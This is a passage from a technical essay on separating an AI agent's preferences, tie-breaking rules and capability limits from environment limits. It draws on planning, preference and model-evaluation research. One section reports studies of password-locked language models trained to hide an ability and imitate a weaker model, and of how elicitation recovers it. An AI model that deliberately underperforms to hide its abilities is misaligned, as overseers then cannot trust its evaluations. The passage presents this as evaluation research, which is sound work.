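The first σ is small when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much. Here *r* is half the distance between the limits, *a*′ = *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1, and A = 1/σ(*a*′*r*)². These adjustments make the probability exactly 1 halfway between the limits and about one half at each limit. If *u* is infinite, so that there can never be too much, the formula becomes the usual one for ability.

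On their scale of risk aversion, the limits for the money question are −3 and 1. With *a* = 1, a model at −1 would choose correctly every time, a model at 1 would do so 54% of the time, and a model at 2 would do so 17%. The researchers estimate θ by finding the value that makes a model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

The study measured four propensities: favouring red over blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. It used about 250 multiple-choice questions for each, written to be easy so that ability would not affect the measurement. GPT-4.1 set the limits for each question using written guidelines.

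The colour questions show how to tell a preference from indifference. Suppose a model must choose the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice if the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong preference does if it holds $200. A model that has no colour preference and picks the first pot when the amounts are equal would choose blue both times. The extra money has the same role as the bonuses that Amin and colleagues add to an agent's rewards.

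The researchers tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o1 and versions of Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1. They used seven system prompts (standing instructions to the model) to shift each propensity, with levels from strongly one way (−3) to strongly the other (+3). The measured propensity usually followed the prompted level, with a correlation of at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity.

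In the exceptions, inability is again hard to tell from unwillingness. Llama 3.2 remained reluctant to answer beyond its knowledge even when prompts encouraged it to. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that it may be unable to follow the prompts or may resist them, but their measurements do not show which.

They then tested whether propensities help predict a model's answers to other questions. They used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, and prompted ten models to be overcautious, neutral or overconfident. For each model, they trained a program to predict which questions it would get right from ratings of the abilities each question required, with and without ratings for propensities. The scores below give the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

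| Prompted behaviour | Abilities only | With the propensity to answer beyond one's knowledge | With all four propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcautious | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| Neutral | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Overconfident | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The researchers also used six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams, none of which was designed to test propensities. When they trained the program on five and tested it on the sixth, adding propensities raised the average score by 0.019 and helped for 10 of 12 models. When the training data included questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance.

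These results support measuring abilities and propensities separately, but propensities add little to predictions about exam-style questions. The researchers expect propensities to matter more when models act over long periods or deal with people, but they have not tested this. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to more propensities. It keeps the assumption that a model should pass a question if and only if its propensity falls within the question's limits, provided that its abilities and other propensities don't affect the result. Anyone applying this assumption to a hard planning task would first have to check that condition.

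### Bringing out a hidden ability

Prompts may fail to bring out an ability that further training would reveal. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024) trained language models to perform well on a task when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because the researchers knew the models had the ability, they could check whether an elicitation method brought it out without the password.

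A few high-quality demonstrations of the task were often enough to restore the full ability. Training on one task could also unlock others, even some the researchers had locked with different passwords. When the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning still often worked. They warned that elicitation might be less reliable when nobody can provide good demonstrations, for example because the model is better at the task than any person.

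Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *The Elicitation Game* with models whose abilities were harder to unlock. Prompting still revealed the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only further training revealed it. Someone who tried only prompting there would have wrongly concluded that the model could not do the task.

Further training can also teach the agent a new ability. If the arm puts A on B after 100,000 practice runs, it may not have been able to do so before them. Five demonstrations are less likely to have taught it the whole skill, so success after five is stronger evidence that the arm already had at least part of the skill.

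### Why success and failure count differently

If the arm puts A on B, it could do so in that state and with that request. A few repetitions are enough to rule out luck, since an arm that succeeded only 5% of the time would have about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

Failure is weaker evidence because a claim of inability covers every permitted way of getting the agent to try. If 40 prompts have failed, another might still work. A single failure shows even less. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail one question because of random variation in its output, ambiguous wording or a program that misreads its answer. Yamamoto (2021), in *“Unwilling” versus “Unable”*, makes a similar point about chimpanzees. They have the cognitive basis for some social and cultural behaviours that they do not perform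 in everyday life, so the absence of a behaviour does not prove that they are incapable of it.

Failed attempts to elicit an ability can still make it unlikely that a model has it. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it, and her elicitation method reveals the ability in 90% of the models that have it. If the method fails, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to about 9%. Researchers can use password-locked models to estimate the 90% figure, but the estimate may be too high for a model whose ability is hidden another way. A second attempt with the same method may also fail for the same reason as the first.

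No number of failed attempts can reduce the probability to zero. To prove that the arm cannot put A on B, the engineer would need a different kind of evidence, such as a list of the arm's actions showing that none of them can move the lid.

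## The view that the planner's own model and search must be examined

An engineer who can open the arm's software can read the *planning model*, which lists the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs, along with the starting state and the goal. A separate search program uses this model to look for a plan. A lid on B, or a higher cost for reaching B, would be in the model. A tie-breaking rule, or a cut-off after a few hundred states, would be in the search program. By examining both, the engineer can distinguish causes that produce identical records of behaviour.

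Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) define the model and the search separately in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. They describe an agent's *planning capability* as a function from planning models to plans, which is partial because the agent may return no plan for some models. The result depends on the search strategy, the estimate of remaining cost that guides it, and the time and memory available. Two planners with the same model can therefore return different plans, or one may return none.

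### Asking "why A rather than B?"

People who see a plan mostly want to know about the alternatives. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans for three problems and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". In 75 questions, participants asked why the plan included a certain action at all, and in another 35 they asked why it used one action rather than another at some point. About 90% of all questions had the form "Why A rather than B?"

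To answer such a question, Krarup and colleagues add B to the planning model as a requirement and run the same planner again. They call this *model restriction*. Every plan for the restricted model is also a plan for the original one, so the planner could in principle have returned it the first time. The user then compares the two plans and their costs and can add more requirements.

Suppose the arm has a longer task that still ends with A on either B or C. Its planner returns a plan that costs 10 and puts A on C. To find out why A did not go on B, the engineer changes the goal to require A on B. If the model is accurate and the planner always returns a lowest-cost plan, she can interpret the result as follows.

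| Result when the goal requires A on B | What it means |
|---|---|
| A plan that costs 10 | The planner ranks the two plans equally, and a tie-breaking rule picked C |
| A plan that costs 12 | The arm prefers C, because B costs 2 more |
| A proof that no plan exists | An environment limit rules out B |
| No answer before the time limit | Undecided: there may be no plan, or the planner may be unable to find one |

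After a result of 10, she can look for the tie-breaking rule by swapping the order of the two actions in the input file. If the arm then chooses B in the original task, the order was breaking the tie. If it still chooses C, some other detail of the program may be responsible.

She also has to force the outcome she is asking about. Suppose that in the original short task, lowering A onto B costs 4 instead of 1, so the plan that puts A on B costs 8 and the plan that puts it on C costs 5. If she requires only the action "carry A over B", the planner can carry A over B, continue to C and lower it there, at a cost of 7. She would see a difference of 2 between plans that both put A on C, when putting A on B actually costs 3 more than putting it on C. Requiring A to end up on B avoids this.

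Krarup and colleagues found the same problem in an invented warehouse, where two robots, Tom and Jerry, deliver pallets in a plan that takes about 20 minutes. To force an action, their system adds a fact that becomes true when a robot takes the action, and makes that fact part of the goal. When they required Tom to set up a particular shelf, the new plan took 23 minutes, but neither robot used the shelf. When they made the requirement stricter, so that the action had to help achieve a goal, the plan took 29 minutes and had Tom put a pallet on the shelf and immediately pick it up again.

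### When the comparison misleads

Many planners return the best plan they can find in the time available, which may not be the lowest-cost one. The table above is unreliable for these planners. If the forced plan has a cost of 12, the planner may just have missed one with a cost of 10. If the forced plan has a cost of 9, the planner was not following its own ranking when it chose C, because it had missed a better plan.

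This happened often in the experiments of Krarup and colleagues. They took four problems from each of three standard planning domains and gave the planner 840 restricted versions, based on randomly chosen questions. On the harder problems, many forced plans were better than the originals. In one, where trucks and hoists move and stack crates, the original plan had a length of 256, and replacing one action with a random alternative led to a plan about 85 shorter. An observer who took the original choice for a preference would have been wrong, since the forced plan was far better by the planner's own measure.

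The restriction can also change how well the planner searches. The planner took 245 seconds to solve the same crate problem in its original form, but solved one version with a replaced action almost instantly. Asking about a replaced action fixes the plan up to that action, so the planner has less left to work out. A restriction can also cut off paths that looked promising but led nowhere. It may also change the order in which the planner considers actions, for reasons unrelated to the question. A fast answer about B therefore does not show that the planner would have found B without the restriction.

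An inaccurate model causes a different kind of error. Suppose the model leaves out the glare from C that disrupts the arm's camera. The plan onto B costs 10 in the model, and the engineer concludes that there was a tie. She is right about the planner's ranking, but the arm cannot carry out the plan. If she swapped the lines in the input file, the arm would set off for B and drop the block. Or suppose someone has taken the lid off B without updating the model. The planner can then prove that no plan exists, although the arm's actions would be enough to put A on B. The obstacle is the arm's outdated information about the table, so this is an agent limit.

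Agents that learn their models from experience can make such errors too. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) includes recorded failures by agents that predict the results of their actions before acting. In one, the agent's model rated the chosen plan a success, but the plan failed when the agent carried it out. In a game of Pacman, a ghost caught the agent on its 17th action, although the model had predicted seven further states. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the predictions are wrong.

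Checking a plan against the model catches only some of these problems. Krarup and colleagues use a separate program to test whether every forced plan is valid in the original model. This is useful because planners do make mistakes. *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* (Howe and Dahlman, 2002) examined some of the output from 13 planners and found that some plans reported as solutions would not work. But a validator that uses the planning model will approve any plan that is valid only because the model is wrong. To find the model's errors, the engineer has to let the arm carry out the forced plan.

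### Proving that no plan exists

A planner can prove that B is out of reach by exploring every state it can get to and finding no goal state among them. This is quick for three blocks, which can be arranged on a table in 13 ways, but takes much longer for ten, which can be arranged in about 59 million.

A proof can avoid checking the states one by one by using a set of states with three properties: the starting state is in the set, no action leads out of it, and no state in it satisfies the goal. For the arm with a lid on B, the set can contain every state in which the lid is on B and A is neither on B nor held over it.

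- The starting state belongs to the set, because the lid is on B and A is on the table.
- No action leads out. The arm cannot move the lid, and it can carry A over B only when B is clear.
- No state in the set has A on B.

The arm therefore cannot put A on B, however long the plan is. The same three checks work for ten blocks or a thousand. A separate program can carry them out, so the engineer does not have to trust the search that produced the set. However, the proof covers only the actions in the model, which do not include a technician lifting the lid.

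A proof that B is impossible may not tell a user what prevents it. One way to explain this is to remove facts and conditions from the model as long as the problem stays impossible. The agent can do everything in the simplified model that it could do in the full one, and possibly more, so if the simplified model has no plan, the full one has none either. For the arm, the engineer can remove the gripper, the costs and the other blocks. A user can easily understand what remains: B must be clear, and no action can make it clear. Krarup and colleagues do not try to explain impossibility themselves, but they refer to work by Sreedharan, Srivastava, Smith and Kambhampati (2019) and suggest that a system like theirs could show users what prevents the planner from solving a restricted problem.

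In practice, a planner often returns neither a plan nor a proof. Krarup and colleagues left out any restricted problem that was provably impossible, but the planner still found no plan for 86 of the 840 within the time limit. The limit was three minutes for every original problem except the crate problem that took 245 seconds, which had six minutes and still accounted for 29 of the failures.

Another 20 came from two small problems about scheduling astronauts' work. The researchers ran ten tests on each problem, forbidding one action from the original plan each time, and got no plan in any test. One of the original plans had only 12 actions, so the forbidden actions may have been essential, in which case the failures would be environment limits. The researchers could not establish this, because it is difficult to prove that a planning problem has no solution. For models with numerical quantities,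 such as fuel, no algorithm can decide every case.

The hardest problems tend to be near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable ones, and each added requirement can push a problem towards that boundary. In a second experiment, Krarup and colleagues added up to 12 requirements, one at a time, to each of 30 problems. With five minutes per attempt, the planner could still solve 20 of the problems with all 12 requirements. When it failed, the cause was usually a single requirement rather than a gradual increase in difficulty. An engineer who reaches a timeout can therefore learn something by removing the last requirement or slightly weakening it, although this does not settle whether the original problem has a solution.

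### Testing a learned policy against a planner

A learned policy may have no planning model, but an engineer can write one for its environment and use an ordinary planner for comparison. In *action-policy testing*, a program generates many starting states and runs the policy from each. When the policy fails, the planner searches for a plan from the same state. If it finds one, the failure is due to an agent limit. If it proves that no plan exists, the failure is due to an environment limit. If it runs out of time, the cause remains unknown.

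The tester does not always need the planner. Suppose every action sequence that reaches the goal from one state also reaches it from a second. If the policy succeeds from the first state but fails from the second, a valid plan must exist from the second, because the actions from the successful run would work there too.

With the lid on C, the arm puts A on B. Removing the lid from the table cannot block any of the movements the arm made, so the same movements should still put A on B when both blocks are clear. If a policy-following arm does not then put A on B when asked, a limit in the environment cannot be the reason. This argument fails in the example with only one lid, because the technician moves the lid from C to B, which blocks the plan.

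*Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a robot with a library of learned skills. Before testing the library on twelve new combinations of skills, the researchers had a scripted planner complete all twelve, so any failure by the library could not be because the task was impossible. On two arrangements of a drawer, however, the scripted planner failed too, so the researchers concluded that they could not blame every failure on the library. The planner's failure does not prove that those two tasks are impossible.

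The researchers also examined individual failures. In one task, the robot pushed a drawer shut while grasping an object, and none of its skills could open the drawer from where its arm then was. In another, it could not retrieve a peg when the cover over it was already open, because the skill's training examples had not started with the cover open. These runs failed because the library had no suitable skill for the situation. In other cases, the robot had a usable skill but chose a different one. Both kinds of failure are agent limits if the robot cannot complete the task, but they need different repairs.

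### How input order affects what a planner can solve

Howe and Dahlman measured how often reordering the input changes whether a planner succeeds. They took 410 problems from a planning competition held in 2000 and made ten new versions of each by randomly reordering the actions in the file and the preconditions within each action. The new versions have the same valid plans as the originals. The table shows results for five of the 13 planners, which the researchers identified only by letters.

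| Planner | Problems solved in every version | Problems solved in no version | Problems solved in some versions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 111 | 132 | 167 |
| I | 109 | 134 | 167 |
| F | 112 | 138 | 160 |
| C | 318 | 74 | 18 |
| L | 112 | 284 | 14 |

All 13 planners solved some versions of a problem but failed on others. Planners E, I and F did this on about 40% of the problems. The proportion is higher if we leave out the problems that a planner never solved. Of the 278 problems that planner E solved in at least one version, it failed on another version of 167, or 60%. Planner L looks very stable partly because it failed on every version of 284 problems.

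Some of the planners in the study made random choices during their search, so a few of the mixed results may have come from chance rather than from the order of the lines in the file. Even so, a single failure by one of the more sensitive planners is poor evidence of what it can do, because moving a few lines could turn the failure into a success without changing the actions, their costs or the computer.

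More time would probably not have had the same effect. In their main experiments, Howe and Dahlman gave each planner 30 minutes per problem. Most runs that ended in success or a declared failure did so early, and the researchers concluded that any limit above 15 minutes would have given much the same results for their problems. However, a few solutions arrived within two minutes of the deadline.

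### How a tie-breaking rule can create an agent limit

The input order affects many parts of a planner at once, but Asai and Fukunaga isolated the tie-breaking rule by changing nothing else. They tested A* on 1,104 competition problems from 35 domains, with limits of five minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. The next table shows how many problems the planner solved with LMcut, a standard method for calculating *h*, a state's estimated remaining cost. The state's estimated total cost is *f*.

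| How the planner settles ties in *f* | Oldest state first | Newest state first | Random choice (average of ten runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By this rule alone | 443 | 558 | 449 |
| By lowest *h*, then by this rule | 558 | 565 | 559 |

The planner solved 115 more problems when it took the newest state first instead of the oldest. The difference was only 7 when it compared *h* before age, because that leaves fewer ties. With another method for calculating *h*, the differences were 30 without this comparison and 5 with it.

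The tie-breaking rule has such a large effect because A* must explore every state whose *f* is below the cost of the best plan, but only some of the states whose *f* equals that cost. In many competition problems, almost all the states A* might explore are in this second group. The group is especially large when many actions have zero cost, since the planner can then take several of them in a row without changing *f* or *h*. In two such domains, taking the newest state first reduced the number of states evaluated to less than a tenth.

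Suppose a planner has reached the last group, every state leads to two new ones at no cost, and every path reaches a goal after 20 steps. A planner that takes the oldest state first explores all the states at one depth before going deeper, so it must explore 1,048,575 states before it takes a goal off its list. A planner that takes the newest state first follows one path and reaches a goal after exploring 20 states. If both must stop after 100,000 states, only the second planner solves the problem.

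The two planners have the same model and costs, and each would return a lowest-cost plan given unlimited time. Yet the planner that takes the oldest state first has an agent limit, which comes entirely from its tie-breaking rule. An agent's behaviour can therefore be due to both a tie-breaking rule and a limit. An arm might always put A on C because its tie-breaking rule uses up the available time on arrangements involving C. Its engineer could remove the limit by changing one line of code, without giving the arm a better gripper or a faster computer.

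Taking the newest state first is not always better. If the only goals are a few steps away, the planner may miss them while it follows a long path in another direction. Asai and Fukunaga developed a rule that spreads the search over different depths, and it did significantly better than the standard rules in domains with free actions. The best rule tested in *Analyzing Tie-Breaking Strategies for the A\* Algorithm* also solved significantly more problems than the standard method. Fukunaga proves that, for any two standard rules, neither always explores fewer states than the other, so an engineer cannot remove this source of agent limits by choosing one standard rule for every problem.

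Ties are also common in puzzles without free actions. *Solving Flood-It Puzzles* (2026) applies A* to a game in which the player changes the colour of a growing area until it fills the board. Here *f* is an estimated number of moves, so it is a small whole number. The list of states waiting to be explored can be very long, so many of them must share the same *f*.

Costs can also create agent limits. Asai and Fukunaga changed the costs in several domains so that only actions that use an important resource had a cost. In a domain about moving passengers between floors, their planner solved 15 of 20 problems with the original costs, but 7 when only upward lift movements had a cost. The available actions were the same, but the new ranking of plans made some problems too hard for the planner. The change helped in a few other domains, including one where the number solved rose from 12 to 16. An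 engineer who raises the cost of B to discourage the arm from using it may therefore also affect whether the planner can find a plan at all.

### Examining agents that learned to plan

Some learned agents still build a search tree that people can inspect. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) describes an agent that plays a strategy game in which the players try to destroy each other's bases. The agent predicts the states that different actions would lead to and uses a trained network to evaluate them. In one tree, a predicted path included a state in which the agent had already lost. The evaluation of that state did not reflect the loss, so the agent ranked the path wrongly. In another tree, two similar sequences of actions led to almost identical states, but the network predicted that the bottom base would be destroyed in one and the top base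 in the other.

The agent ranked the path it took higher because of a mistaken evaluation. Someone who saw only its moves might conclude that it preferred that path, and in a sense they would be right. But if the mistake prevents the agent from finding a winning plan, it also limits the agent's ability to win. The researchers used what they had seen to write scripts that looked for similar flaws in all the search trees from six games the agent had lost.

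Other agents have no search tree. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. "Model-free" means nobody gave the network a model of the game or a search procedure. It learned a policy from practice, yet the researchers found evidence that it forms plans internally.

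The researchers began with *probes*, simple programs that try to read a particular fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while it runs). A probe might, for example, indicate that the agent is going to push a box left from a certain square. The researchers then followed how plans formed in the activations before the agent acted. Because a probe can pick up information that the network does not use, they also altered the activations to test whether the plans affected the agent's behaviour, and found that they did. The network formed these plans through a process that closely resembled a search working forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at the same time.

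The plans emerged in training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation before acting. If a network fails a puzzle but solves it with more time to compute, a valid plan exists and the network can carry it out, so the original failure was probably due to insufficient planning, which is one kind of agent limit.

Reading a network's plan shows what it is about to do, but not why it chose that plan over another. If a probe finds only the route onto C in the arm's activations, the arm may prefer C, may have picked it by a tie-breaking rule, or may have failed to find the route onto B. An engineer could then change the activations to represent the route onto B. If the arm then put A on B, she would know that it could carry out that plan, although it might still be unable to find the plan by itself.

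## Whether changing the task reveals the cause

Even a million repetitions of the robot arm putting A on C would not show why it does so, so an engineer who cannot inspect its software has to change the task and see whether the choice changes too. The five views differ on how much she can learn this way. On the conditional account of ability, reliable success after a request for "A on B" shows that the arm could have put A on B all along. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, however, because each test only adds one more state to the record of the arm's policy, and many combinations of reward and planner fit the longer record.

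The tests therefore rely on the assumptions that the arm ranks and searches for plans in the same way in every test, and that it counts an added penalty against a plan. Armstrong and Mindermann deliberately left these assumptions out. An engineer often has good reason to make them about a machine built to do a job.

Suppose that four arms all put A on C whenever C is clear. The engineer does not know which of them she has.

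- With the first arm, a lid covers B at those times (an environment limit).
- The second stops its search before it finds the plan onto B (an agent limit).
- The third finds both plans, but using B costs it 0.4 more (a preference).
- The fourth has equal costs for both plans and takes C because the input file lists C first (a tie-breaking rule).

She can make five changes, and the table shows what each arm should do.

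| Change | Environment limit | Agent limit | Preference | Tie-breaking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for A on B | Fails | Fails, unless the new goal makes the search easier | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Block C and leave everything else alone | Fails | Fails, unless blocking C makes the search easier | Uses B | Uses B |
| Charge for using C | Uses C at any charge | Uses C at any charge | Uses B once the charge exceeds 0.4 | Uses B at any charge |
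| List B first | Uses C | Uses C, unless the new order helps the search | Uses C | Uses B |
| Allow more planning time | Still cannot use B | May now use B when asked | Uses C | Usually uses C |

Asking for B and blocking C distinguish agent and environment limits from preferences and tie-breaking rules. Adding the charge and changing the order distinguish a preference from a tie-breaking rule, and allowing extra time can distinguish an agent limit from an environment limit. No single change distinguishes all four causes.

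### Asking for B

Krarup and colleagues could force an outcome by editing a planning model, but an engineer with a black-box agent can only request one, and the request may have no effect. A trained policy that takes no goal as input will carry A to C whatever she asks for. She may still be able to command the arm herself to lift A, carry it over B and lower it. If A ends up on B, a valid plan exists and the motors can carry it out, so the environment is not what prevents the agent from doing it.

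An agent that accepts goals can also reveal what it expects to happen. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers goals that an agent can meet in either of two incompatible ways. A competent agent's choice shows which way is more likely to succeed.

For example, the arm might have to lower A onto B ten times, with no way of failing on purpose. Before it starts, it must bet on whether it will succeed more than eight times. The engineer then offers the same bet with nine in place of eight. If the arm bets on more than eight successes but not on more than nine, it is acting as if each attempt has a chance of success between about 84% and 93%. In that case, the arm probably has some reason for avoiding B other than expecting to drop the block.

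Richens and colleagues prove that a suitable set of such choices reveals the probability P of each result of each action, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. With P = 0.9, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.064.

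The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover a lid that the arm cannot move. It also assumes that the agent plans ahead, because one that pursues only immediate results may reveal nothing about these probabilities. Another difficulty is that general agents do better on some tasks than on others, as *World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out. It proposes testing one step at a time, with goals whose best chance of success depends only on that step. An engineer could use such goals to test how the arm lowers A onto B, even if it was unreliable at other steps.

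### Blocking C

The arm's ordinary record includes a blocking test, because the arm puts A on B whenever the lid covers C. That test doesn't rule out any of the four causes, since covering C can also remove the glare, shorten the search or uncover B.

To deal with this, the engineer can block C in several ways with different side effects. A transparent lid does not remove the glare, using a second lid keeps the first one on B, and an instruction never to use C changes nothing on the table. If the arm uses B in all three cases, neither the glare nor a lid on B can explain why it normally uses C.

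*CAPTA* (2026) uses a similar change to identify which language model is running an agent. Two models may share a favourite answer and look alike until the tester removes it and their next choices differ. Blocking C similarly shows which plan the arm falls back on, but not whether the arm had ranked that plan below C or equal to it.

### Adding a small cost

Leonard Savage suggested in 1954 that small sums of money could reveal indifference. If someone is indifferent between two options, any bonus for the one she didn't choose should make her switch to it. If she prefers the one she chose, a small enough bonus for the other shouldn't change her choice. Penalizing the arm for choosing C has the same effect as giving it a bonus for choosing B.

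| Charge for using C | Tie | Preference for C worth 0.4 | Unable to use B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 0.01 | B | C | C |
| 0.3 | B | C | C |
| 0.5 | B | B | C |
| 100 | B | B | C |

The smallest charge limits what the engineer can conclude, because a charge of 0.01 would also override a preference worth 0.005. If the arm's choices are noisy, it will gradually switch from using block C to using block B as the charge rises, and the charge at which it uses each block half the time measures the preference.

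Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, works out when Savage's idea is valid. He separates what an agent chooses from what it likes. His example is a shopper choosing between bundles of two goods. She always takes the bundle with the larger total quantity, and if the totals are equal, the one with more of the first good. Her tastes might match her choices exactly, she might care only about the total, or she might not care which bundle she gets and choose out of habit.

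Danan proves that an observer can recover the agent's ranking under four assumptions. The agent can compare any two options, and it always takes an option that it strictly prefers. Its ranking is continuous, which roughly means that a clear preference survives a small enough change to the options. Every option also has a slightly better one close to it. In the example, only a ranking by total quantity meets these conditions. A tie then shows up as a sudden jump in behaviour, because an arbitrarily small charge reverses the choice.

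The assumption of continuity matters for the arm. Suppose its maker wanted it to use C whenever C cost no more than B, because customers liked how the finished stack looked. The arm would minimise cost first and favour C second. A charge of 0.01 on C would make it switch to B, just as it would if C were chosen only because it came first in a file. Only swapping the lines in the file would reveal the difference. Danan's conditions exclude this kind of ranking, so an engineer who relied on the charge alone would wrongly conclude there was a tie.

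The arm may also ignore the charge, and a tie would then look like an inability. She can avoid this by making the usual plan worse in a way the arm already takes into account, such as moving C farther away. Amin and Singh do something similar with the walls of a maze. In their example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square, *x*, and another square, *y*, may or may not be worth anything to it. After changing the walls, the experimenter finds that the agent goes to *y* if *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four. Both squares must therefore be worth something, and the distances show roughly how their values compare.

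A single layout can badly mislead an observer. Amin and Singh simulated agents on 10×10 grids in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best method that used only one grid misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise finds that the observer needs at least two sufficiently different environments to recover a reward, apart from a constant added everywhere. It mentions changing friction or the mass of objects as common ways to vary an environment, and both would be easy to do with a robot arm.

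### When the agent ranks neither plan

So far the arm has been able to compare the two plans. An agent has *incomplete preferences* if, for some pair of options, it neither ranks one above the other nor counts them as equal.

Suppose the plan onto C takes 5 seconds and causes 2 units of wear, while the plan onto B takes 6 seconds and causes 1 unit. An arm that adds the two numbers gets 7 for both plans, so the plans tie. A second arm ranks a plan higher only if that plan is no worse on either measure and better on at least one. It ranks neither plan higher here, because C is quicker and B causes less wear. If C is first in the file, both arms use C.

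*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes the same point about bundles of apples and oranges. Whether someone is indifferent between two bundles or cannot compare them depends on that person's preferences, not just on how apples differ from oranges.

Adding a small delay to C distinguishes the two arms. If C takes an extra 0.5 seconds, the arm that adds the numbers gets a total of 7.5 for C and switches to B. The other arm stays with C, which is still faster at 5.5 seconds. It switches only when the delay reaches 1 second, because B is then at least as fast and causes less wear.

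An engineer who tested only penalties would probably report that the arm prefers C by about 1 second. But if she listed B first, the arm with incomplete preferences would use B, whereas an arm that preferred C would still use C. A choice that changes with the order but stays the same under a small penalty is therefore a sign of incomplete preferences. It isn't proof, since an arm that gives a fixed bonus to the first option listed could behave the same way.

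In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) discusses a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, an onlooker can predict which one it will reach, but at the start the mule would have accepted either plan. Petersen argues more broadly that a record of what an agent did does not show which other plans it would have accepted.

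Petersen also proposes a rule that stops such an agent from ending up with something worse than it could have had. Among the acceptable plans, the agent may pick any that is not strictly worse than another plan it could have followed earlier. This rule could make a series of tests misleading. Suppose the arm passes up C with no penalty, and then has to choose between B and C, where C now carries a 0.5-second penalty. The rule makes it use B, because penalized C is worse than the C it turned down, even though it does not rank B above penalized C. An engineer who looked only at the second choice would wrongly infer from the effect of the penalty that B and C had been tied. She should start each test afresh, so that the arm does not treat it as part of a longer task.

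Forcing a choice can also make an agent seem less capable than it is. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a fully rational agent that must state a preference between options it cannot compare can appear to have limited rationality. An observer might then attribute the choice to poor planning when the actual cause is that the agent does not rank those options.

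One alternative is to let the agent choose more than one option. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, did this with 138 people, who saw 50 menus of consumer goods and could pick several items from each. Most chose approximately as if maximising a consistent ranking, and their choices revealed at least one genuine indifference and typically more than three. An engineer could ask a planner for every plan it rates best, if it can return more than one. But a planner that returns two plans may be unable to compare them rather than indifferent between them. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* argues that an observer may be able to tell these two cases apart from choices, but this requires a theory of choice that links decisions across different sets of options.

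### Changing the order, the names or the time

If listing B first makes the arm use B, the order of the file probably decided a tie. The engineer can conclude less if the arm still uses A. *Reformulation Techniques for Automated Planning* (2023) notes that a new order may have little effect on planners that rearrange their input internally. Such a planner could sort the blocks by colour and pick the first, so the engineer would see A on C every time and wrongly rule out a tie-breaking rule.

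A switch to B can mislead her too, because a new order can help a planner find a plan it had missed, as Howe and Dahlman's results suggest. She can check this by restoring the old order and asking for B by name. If the arm succeeds, it did not need the new order to find the plan.

Adding a shortcut to the file can cause the same problem. A *macro* is a sequence of actions that a planner can use as a single action, such as "lift A and place it on B". *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines* reports that a macro can greatly improve a planner's performance or make it worse, depending on how carefully it is placed. An engineer who adds a macro to help the arm reach B should therefore try it in several positions in the file before she attributes a failure to the arm.

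Renaming tests whether the arm responds to a label. If she swaps the names B and C and the arm moves to the other block, the name probably influenced the choice. This test matters most for agents built on language models, whose answers can change with wording and order. But some names carry information. An agent may avoid "the glass block" because glass can break, and renaming it "block 2" would hide that. She can state the material separately ("block 2 is made of glass") and vary only the label. If the agent then stops avoiding the block, the original label was affecting its choice.

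Extra planning time helps only if the problem is in the planning. If a request for B fails with one second of planning and succeeds with ten, a valid plan existed and the arm needed longer to find it. If the arm switches from C to B when given more time, without being asked to, it may already have ranked B higher and chosen C because it had found no other plan. More time will not stop a gripper from slipping, and it makes no difference to a policy that computes each action in a fixed number of steps.

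### How many failures show an inability

An engineer can learn little from a single failure if the agent's results vary. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the engineer runs a test 25 times, as PCML did with each of its queries, the agent fails every run with probability (1 − *p*)²⁵.

If the agent's true success rate is 10%, the chance of no success in 25 runs is 0.9²⁵, or 0.072. At a true rate of 6%, the chance is 0.213, so more than a fifth of such tests would make the agent look unable to do something it sometimes does.

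After 25 failures in a row, the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 11%, the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.05. This rules out a reliable ability but doesn't establish a hard capability limit, which requires a rate of zero. The engineer would need 299 failures in a row to lower the bound to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%.

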